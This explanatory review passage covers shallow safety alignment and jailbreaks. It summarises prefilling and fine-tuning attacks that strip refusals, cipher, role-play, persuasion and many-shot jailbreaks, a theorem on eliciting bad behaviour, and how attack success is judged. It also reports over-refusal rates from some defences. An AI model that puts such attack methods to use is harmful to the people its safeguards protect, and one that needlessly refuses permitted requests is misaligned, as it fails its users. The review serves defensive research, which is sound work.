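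A model with shallow alignment still has information about harm late in an answer, but ordinary safety training does little to make the model stop. For *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly the further the answer had gone. The states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

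### Why later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues trace this pattern to the answers used in training. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers refuse from the first word, because people don't naturally write half of a dangerous recipe and then decline to continue. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes. If the language model already opens with a refusal almost every time, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise what follows one.

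The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make this product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. The model then never starts that answer itself, but always completes it when somebody else supplies the first token. The KL penalty also favours this shortcut, because only positions where the model's predictions change add to the penalty.

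*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this explanation in a theorem about supervised training and DPO. The basic idea is that a model learns little from a token to which it already assigns high probability. If it gives the correct token probability $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.05 in a base model, which gives a push of 0.95, while a word near the end might have a probability of 0.99, which gives a push of only 0.01.

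Their main assumption, autoregressive consistency, is that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once an answer is far enough along. For any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, in refusals and harmful answers alike. They also assume that the weights $\theta$ have a limited influence, at most $C$, on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. It follows that at late positions the predictions barely respond to small changes in the weights:

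$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{\le t})\big\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \qquad \text{for } t > t_c$$

The training loss has one term per token, so most of its gradient comes from the early tokens. The first update therefore barely changes the late predictions, so the assumption still roughly holds and the same reasoning applies to the next update. Extending the proof to many updates also requires that the predictions vary smoothly with the weights and that the learning rate is low enough to limit the total change in the weights.

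The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is about 0.14 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, but it reaches 1 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, which makes the bound uninformative because the quantity it limits can never exceed 1. Late tokens also far outnumber early ones, so their contributions could add up. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work. The theorem also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so for RLHF the main explanation has to be the one from Qi and colleagues, that training rarely samples harmful openings.

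In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the training signal weakens later in the answer, whether or not the model expects the token. Early tokens influence every prediction that follows, while later tokens depend on a longer context, which the researchers think dilutes the gradient. On this view, safety training starts to change the whole answer but does not finish changing the later parts.

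The researchers looked for the unfinished parts by finding base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. This is a doubtful measure of incomplete learning because probabilities add up to one, so training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, which then count as base-favoured. In harmful contexts, the researchers counted about 45 such tokens at the earliest positions and 35 later on, so the count was highest where training had changed the model most. They also compared a Llama-3.1 base model with an aligned Llama-3 model, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

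Their intervention is more persuasive. Penalising tokens that the base model favoured while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answers reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. Pushing a model away from its base version throughout an answer can therefore protect it, but this does not explain why the original training left the two so close.

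Lyu and colleagues' account implies that late tokens the model does not expect, such as a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, should produce a strong training signal, while Bach and colleagues' account implies a weak one. Qi and colleagues trained a model on such refusals, placed up to 100 tokens into an answer, and it learned to produce them from 256 safety examples, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account better. Changing the training method can also affect later tokens without such examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Safety training is therefore often shallow, but next-token prediction does not make this inevitable.

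### What safety training leaves in place

If safety training mostly changes how answers begin, a model should still be able to write harmful ones. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, claim more generally that reinforcement learning redistributes probability among things a model can already do, so safety training makes harmful answers rarer without removing the ability to write them. They take the idea of redistribution from studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which did not examine refusals.

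Their own experiment does not test the claim directly. They attacked one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, while combinations succeeded in up to five. The model could therefore still produce harmful text, but a model that had learned something entirely new in safety training could fail in the same way. The experiment does not compare the model with its version before that training.

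Further training provides better evidence that safety-trained models keep their harmful abilities. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test instructions that received the most harmful grade of answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the aligned Llama-2-7B model, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The test covered 11 kinds of prohibited use, including malware and fraud. A model could not have learned all of that from ten examples, so it must have had the ability already.

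Customers can also weaken refusals by accident. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for Llama-2. Screening the training data for harmful content is not enough to prevent weakened refusals. In another 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged, and the rate reached 87.3%. Mixing refusals into the data helped but did not restore the original level of safety.

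Shallow alignment helps explain why so little fine-tuning can undo safety training. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples. Losses and gradients were largest on the first few tokens of each answer, and the model's predictions changed most there. Within six updates, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

More recent tests have found the same fragility. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples raised attack success above 70% for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both released in 2024. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. To exclude attacks that simply wreck a model, it counted only those that lowered the model's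 accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

Size did not protect the models. In a smaller set of experiments, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93. Five of the 21 models had published defences against tampering. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already reduced the model's accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the result has not been shown for open-weight models released in 2026.

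There is good evidence that safety training leaves the capacity for harm largely intact in the models tested. But a model could retain all its knowledge of explosives and still refuse every disguised request for it, so it does not follow, as Shida and colleagues infer, that safety training is unlikely to work against attacks it did not cover. How widely refusal generalises is a separate question from whether someone with access to the weights can remove it.

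### Teaching a model to turn back

Ordinary training data contain almost no refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, so Qi and colleagues wrote some. Each of these recovery examples has a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained the aligned Llama-2-7B model on 256 safety examples, half the time with a harmful start of up to 100 tokens and half the time without one. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

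| Attack on the aligned Llama-2-7B model | Success before recovery training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model stayed nearly as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped least against attacks that used optimised text, which still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests. It also made the model's refusals more likely to survive harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them.

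To address that problem, Qi and colleagues tried a fine-tuning objective that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens of an answer. After training on 100 harmful examples, the Llama model's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The model also learned most harmless tasks about as well as before, though its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose this objective on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can still use the ordinary one.

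How well recovery training works also depends on where the harmful text appears. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages partway through refusals and found that models often abandoned the refusal and continued the harmful passage. A Llama-2 model trained to recover from harmful openings did this in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the passage. Training on passages inserted where the model was most easily diverted lowered the rate to between 3% and 6%. But this training protected no better against harmful openings than the earlier training did, and 100-token openings still succeeded about 21% of the time.

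Bach and colleagues added their penalty on base-favoured tokens to training, and the results varied widely between models. The success rate of harmful openings fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Deciding before answering

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *ShallowDefend*. They reason that if the first tokens largely determine the rest of the answer, a developer can use those tokens for a deliberate decision. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user really wants, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. They designed the method for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

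The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. They knew which were harmful, so they could use a simple rule for the reward, giving 1 if the decision in the last turn was correct and a reply followed it, and 0 otherwise. If no reply had been required, the model could have earned the reward by stating the correct decision and then stopping. In a second version, a classifier judged the reply itself, and the model could also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

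| Model | Safe replies, average of five test sets | Safe replies to human-written attacks | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Harmless XSB requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| with rule-based reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| with classifier reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
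| with rule-based reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| with classifier reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The safety gains are large, although human-written attacks still succeeded against the trained models 24.8% to 41.5% of the time. Both models trained with the rule also refused more than half of the requests in XSB, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ma and colleagues describe the increase in over-refusal as modest, but on XSB it is not. The rate would probably be lower in everyday use, where requests look less alarming.

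Most of the improvement came from training, since instructing the untrained Llama model to use the format raised its average safety score only to 66.3%. The explicit decision mattered more than the assessment before it. When the researchers removed the decision step but kept the assessment, the trained model did worse than the original against human-written attacks.

The reply still depends on a few early tokens. After the decision, the trained model's predictions gradually converge with those it made before training. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision, they could make the reply safer or less safe, although training had made it somewhat more resistant to such changes. Someone who can supply the beginning of an answer could therefore try to supply the decision too. Ma and colleagues tested only scripted attacks and list attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

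## Why jailbreak prompts succeed

Shallow alignment explains why a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it, but not why the model begins one, and chatbot users usually cannot write the first words for it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

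In the formula for an ideally trained model, both causes can reduce the reward advantage of refusing over complying. A compliant answer can get some reward for following an innocent-looking instruction that a refusal would break, and the reward model can miss the harm in a request written in an unfamiliar form.

### Testing the two causes

Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on the two causes, reasoning that the attacks should work if the explanation was right. They tried 30 kinds of input, including the plain request as a control, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them. The researchers read every answer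 and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, without checking whether the on-topic answers were accurate.

| Input | On-topic answers, GPT-4 | On-topic answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Wording rules that make a refusal awkward | 25% | 16% |
| Most effective role-play prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in a standard text encoding | 34% | 38% |
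| Combination that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks and that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

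The better evidence for competing objectives comes from small changes to the attacks. When the researchers reversed the wording rules so that the prompt no longer discouraged refusal, the success rate fell to zero on both models. The prompt was still long and full of odd instructions, so its strangeness alone could not have caused the original result.

The evidence for mismatched generalization is less clear. Encoding only the request worked on GPT-4 9% of the time, against 34% when the answer was encoded too, so a failure to recognise harm in encoded text does not fully explain the attack's success. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening words of an answer normally help guide the model towards refusal, and that encoding them weakens this effect. Attacks based on competing objectives exploit the same dependence on opening words. One jailbreak can therefore draw on both causes, and its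 success rate does not show how much each contributed. The researchers also had no access to the models' training data, and describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-cause explanation a prominent hypothesis, and tries to refine it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered.

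### Helpfulness against refusal

Role-play and persuasion are the main families of attack based on competing objectives. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, classifies them as attacks that use human-designed strategies to make a harmful task seem legitimate. It attributes their success to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. Developers cannot simply train that tendency away, because it is most of what makes a model useful.

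Training against a particular strategy can work, but it has drawbacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and other kinds of attack still succeeded.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and found that it often refused prompts containing well-known jailbreak phrases. Prompts built on strategies that had worked in a pilot still drew substantive guidance on surveillance in 40 of 55 cases. Plain requests did so in 33 of 55 cases, which suggests that many of these topics required no jailbreak. The two sets covered different scenarios, and some of the requests could have been ordinary technical tasks, so the difference between the counts does not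 measure the effect of jailbreaking.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on either model. Persuasion and attacks that adjust to the model's replies accounted for 94% of confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% of Claude Fable 5's. Developers seem to have dealt with many familiar wordings, but attackers who can keep finding new arguments still sometimes succeed. Hussain also cites earlier research in which stronger models were sometimes more susceptible to persuasion than weaker ones, perhaps because they follow arguments better.

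*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance. The user wants the same harmful thing as before, but new framing changes the model's answer. The paper puts sycophancy in the same category, because a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer even though the facts are the same. This is a useful description of what a safe model should do, but it doesn't specify which framing the model should ignore. A novelist's request for a threatening speech and a stalker's request for a threatening letter may differ only in framing, and most people would want the model to treat them differently.

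### Inputs that safety training did not cover

Encoded text is the best-studied case of mismatched generalization. A large model learns common encodings and ciphers in pre-training and can follow instructions written in them, but few people who write safety examples would think to include any. Unusual output formats can have a similar effect. In one test by Wei and colleagues, asking for an answer in a computer data format worked on 34% of the harmful requests to GPT-4 and 9% of those to Claude.

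Ciphers have remained popular with experienced attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from published research, government red-teamers and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Nineteen disguised the request and the answer with a cipher. The researchers chose the collection for variety, so the proportion does not show how common such attacks are, but most came from people attacking safeguards in actual use.

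Languages other than English raise the same problem. A model may have read enough of a language to answer questions in it, even though its safety training contained few or no examples in that language. The gap should be widest for low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training, as long as the model understands them well enough to give a useful answer. Xu and colleagues list weaknesses in multilingual handling and gaps in pre-training data among the flaws that attackers exploit. Wei and colleagues mention translation as a possible disguise but did not measure it separately. They note that developers had reported that safety training carries over between languages, but they think the success of encoded requests is a reason for caution about how far it does. That success is only indirect evidence about languages, since a foreign sentence is much more like ordinary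 training text than an encoded one is.

If gaps in the safety data fully determined which jailbreaks work, two models trained on identical data should fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. The researchers trained three base models on each of 25 pre-training datasets, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They tested each model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampling 20 answers to each, and measured how similar any two models were in which prompts worked.

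Two models from the same pre-training run agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. After a new pre-training run, the most effective attack template stayed the same in just 27% of comparisons. Mismatched generalization can account for the broad agreement between models, but the exact location of the gaps depends partly on chance. The data had more effect on how often a model failed overall, explaining about half of the variation. These were very small models, and larger ones might agree more.

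### Long contexts full of examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many-shot jailbreaking misuses this ability by filling a long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. It involves both causes above, since learning from context is a useful skill that conflicts with refusal, and safety training may contain few prompts this long.

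*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested many-shot attacks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out reasoning before they answer. In one experiment, the attacker's examples were meant to make the model give wrong answers to mathematics problems. More examples made the attack more successful. On some tasks, a little extra reasoning also helped the attacker, probably because the model needed it to work out the pattern in the examples, but enough reasoning brought the success rate close to zero.

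Many-shot attacks were much less effective on requests for harmful information, succeeding less than 5% of the time. The rate reached 25% when the same requests were reworded, but the researchers found that many of the reworded requests were ambiguous, so answering them was not clearly wrong.

### A theorem about behaviour that remains possible

RLHF makes harmful answers rarer without reducing their probability to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this leaves every such model open to attack. They give each sentence a behaviour score between −1, for very bad, and +1, for very good. They then treat the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

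$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ can be tiny. But one component is responsible for a whole text, so everything written so far is evidence about which one it is. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the ill-behaved component changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha_s$ according to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_s} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that $P_-$ would be much more likely to produce than $P_+$ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. The theorem needs two assumptions to guarantee that such prompts exist. First, $P_-$ must behave badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. In a text written by $P_-$, each new sentence must on average add more than a fixed amount $\beta$ to the logarithm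 of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. The ratio then tends to grow exponentially with the number of sentences, which eventually outweighs any fixed $\alpha$. For any small $\epsilon$, the theorem states that some prompt of

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 30 (a weight of about one in ten trillion for the ill-behaved component), $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 6.7, so seven sentences are enough. If the developer samples 16 answers and shows only the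 best behaved, the attacker needs about half a sentence more. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt also means the attacker must write more, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

Nobody can extract the true $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-13B to behave badly and used the result as a substitute. They gave the original model longer and longer texts written by the substitute. The original model's behaviour deteriorated at about the length their theory predicted, roughly three sentences. They estimated that $\beta$ was five times as large for the safety-trained model as for its base model, and they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

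### Whether the theorem applies to real models

The abstract states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model to have a persistent ill-behaved component. A model that writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, has no such component, and no prompt can raise the chance that its next sentence is harmful above 1%. If it had a component of weight $\alpha$ that always wrote harmful sentences, the chance of $n$ harmful sentences in a row would be at least $\alpha$. Instead, that chance is $0.01^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

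Real models are not like that, because they adapt to the style and apparent author of a text. But they may not fit the mixture exactly either. Qi and colleagues tried to stop harmful text from making more harmful text likely by training on recovery examples, which teach a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. If such training worked completely, the assumption about $P_-$ would fail, but some attacks still worked after it.

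The experiment also concerned attitudes, such as how agreeable the model was and whether it opposed immigration, and scored one sentence at a time. It is much easier to get a model to express a hostile opinion than to get it to write a long and accurate set of dangerous instructions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could be quite different for such instructions.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a jailbreak prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it or how much work that would take. Wolf and colleagues could make their substitute because they had the model's weights. A person with only query access has to search by trial and error, and the company may limit prompt length, block suspicious accounts or filter the answers. The theorem still gives developers a good reason not to rely on making bad behaviour rare, at least in models that adapt their behaviour to the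 preceding text.

### Larger models

Wei and colleagues expected these weaknesses to persist as models improve. In their view, competing objectives come from what training rewards, which a larger model does not change, while mismatched generalization could get worse as models learn to understand more kinds of input. In their tests, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear answer to 91% of the encoded requests and a harmful one to only 3%, apparently because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

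The most direct recent evidence that size helps comes from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026). Pal gave 12 models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows nine of the models, and its last column gives the factor by which the jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer.

| Model | Parameters | Success, plain | Success, with jailbreak | Odds multiplied by |
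|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 |
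| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 7.4 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models were much safer. But size was not the only difference, because Pal ran the smaller models locally in compressed form and used the larger ones through online services, which may have had their own filters. Phi-3.5-mini also did better than Mixtral, which is more than ten times its size. Jailbreak prompts raised the odds of harm at least 5.7-fold in all 12 models. The larger models had lower rates of harm with a jailbreak mostly because their rates were already lower without one.

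Other studies find that resistance to jailbreaks does not improve steadily with size. *JailBound* (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma, and in each series a medium-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but 30.8% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Pal cites an earlier benchmark that found no effect of size between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Pal also cites a study of models derived from DeepSeek in which one computer-optimised attack worked better on larger models. Very small models do seem especially vulnerable to ready-made jailbreak prompts. Among larger models, differences in safety training probably matter more than size.

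Larger models could still make defence easier in the long run. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared how much attackers and defenders gain from extra computing power when defenders train a model on attacks. Attackers gained more at every model size tested, but the trend suggested that defenders might gain more once models are large enough. The experiments used classification tasks such as spam detection, so it is uncertain whether the trend would hold for refusals.

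### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning could address mismatched generalization more directly than model size does. A model that works through a disguised request may recognise what the user is asking for and then apply a rule it learned from ordinary requests. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning usually lowered the success rate of attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, often to near zero, although they had not trained the models against these attacks. The clearest improvements came on tasks with unambiguous rules, such as solving a sum while ignoring planted instructions.

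Researchers found that more reasoning did little to protect o1 when another language model kept rewriting harmful requests until one worked, which usually took only a few attempts. The successful rewrites often dropped the stated bad intention and asked for general information on the same subject, which OpenAI's policy may allow. The researchers therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the policy more than a failure of the model. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but the conflict between helpfulness and caution remains if the rule doesn't settle whether to help.

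Tests with human attackers showed a more modest effect. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. The attackers still reached their target of 20 successful prompts at every level.

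Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, provided that the attacker cannot see the reasoning. If the attacker can see it, longer reasoning makes them less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. If this is right, reasoning helps least where safety training has the largest gaps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which making a model skip its reasoning improved its defence.

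Teaching a model to reason can also damage its existing safety training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with versions given further training in reasoning. Accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but among models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, the share of adversarial prompts handled safely fell from 80% to 20%. The training also caused needless refusals. Models trained on written examples of reasoning refused 82.7% of ordinary questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. This damage is a risk of training for accuracy alone rather than a necessary effect of reasoning, because developers can include safety examples in the reasoning training.

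New frontier models usually combine greater ability, more reasoning and more safety work, so it is hard to tell which of them caused an improvement. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as prompts that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, and found none for the latest Claude and GPT models. For xAI's Grok, an expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for version 4.3 and none for version 4.5, but the number did not fall in any of the other four areas. A general gain from scale or reasoning should have helped in all five areas, so the improvement in biology probably came from work aimed at that subject.

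## How jailbreak success is measured

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, usually a program, classifies the model's response as compliant. The rates in the previous sections are hard to compare because researchers differ in which requests they choose, how many attempts they allow for each, and what they count as compliance. A high rate does not show that the responses would help anyone do harm.

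### The requests

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier work on automated attacks had used at least nine different test procedures, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. Even changing how much text the model wrote could move the success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for stock phrases. Their benchmark fixed the length at 512 tokens and supplied a common set of 510 harmful tasks. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found no attack that worked on every model and no defence that stopped every attack.

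Many of the requests in older tests were poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular collection, ask for bomb-making instructions, so success on that one topic counts many times. Other collections included questions nobody could answer, such as whether the user has cancer based on symptoms the prompt never lists. Some requests were not really forbidden, such as one about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places. GPT-4 readily answered it, and such answers raise the success rate without revealing a weakness.

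Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests that current models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes the answers easy to check, but a successful jailbreak then gives the attacker little that a search engine would not. HarmBench partly addresses this with 100 tasks that come with specific background material, so a general web page would be much less useful for them.

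### The judge

The simplest method looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ratings.

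Their own judge is a language model that answers three questions about each response. It decides whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The StrongREJECT judge gives a score of zero to refusals and to willing answers with no useful content. Its scores were only 0.01 above human ratings on average, as were those of the HarmBench classifier. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that StrongREJECT did consistently well and HarmBench remained competitive, although a newer judge that splits each request into smaller criteria did better than either.

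Translated requests still make jailbreak success hard to measure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into languages with little training text and sent them to three open models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of the 50 final answers they examined from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. The Qwen3 judge can also be more lenient than other methods. It gave an attack based on fiction a success rate of 37.3%, while a classifier trained on human preferences gave the same attack zero.

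Two judges can disagree about which model is safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same set of answers from two Llama models. The models produced these answers under an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request.

| Judge | Success against Llama-2-7B | Success against Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
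| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the moderation tool, which is given only the answer, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels come from one person and show almost no difference between the models. Large differences are safer to rely on, since all eight judges scored a second attack, which alters the model's internal activations, as far more effective than the first.

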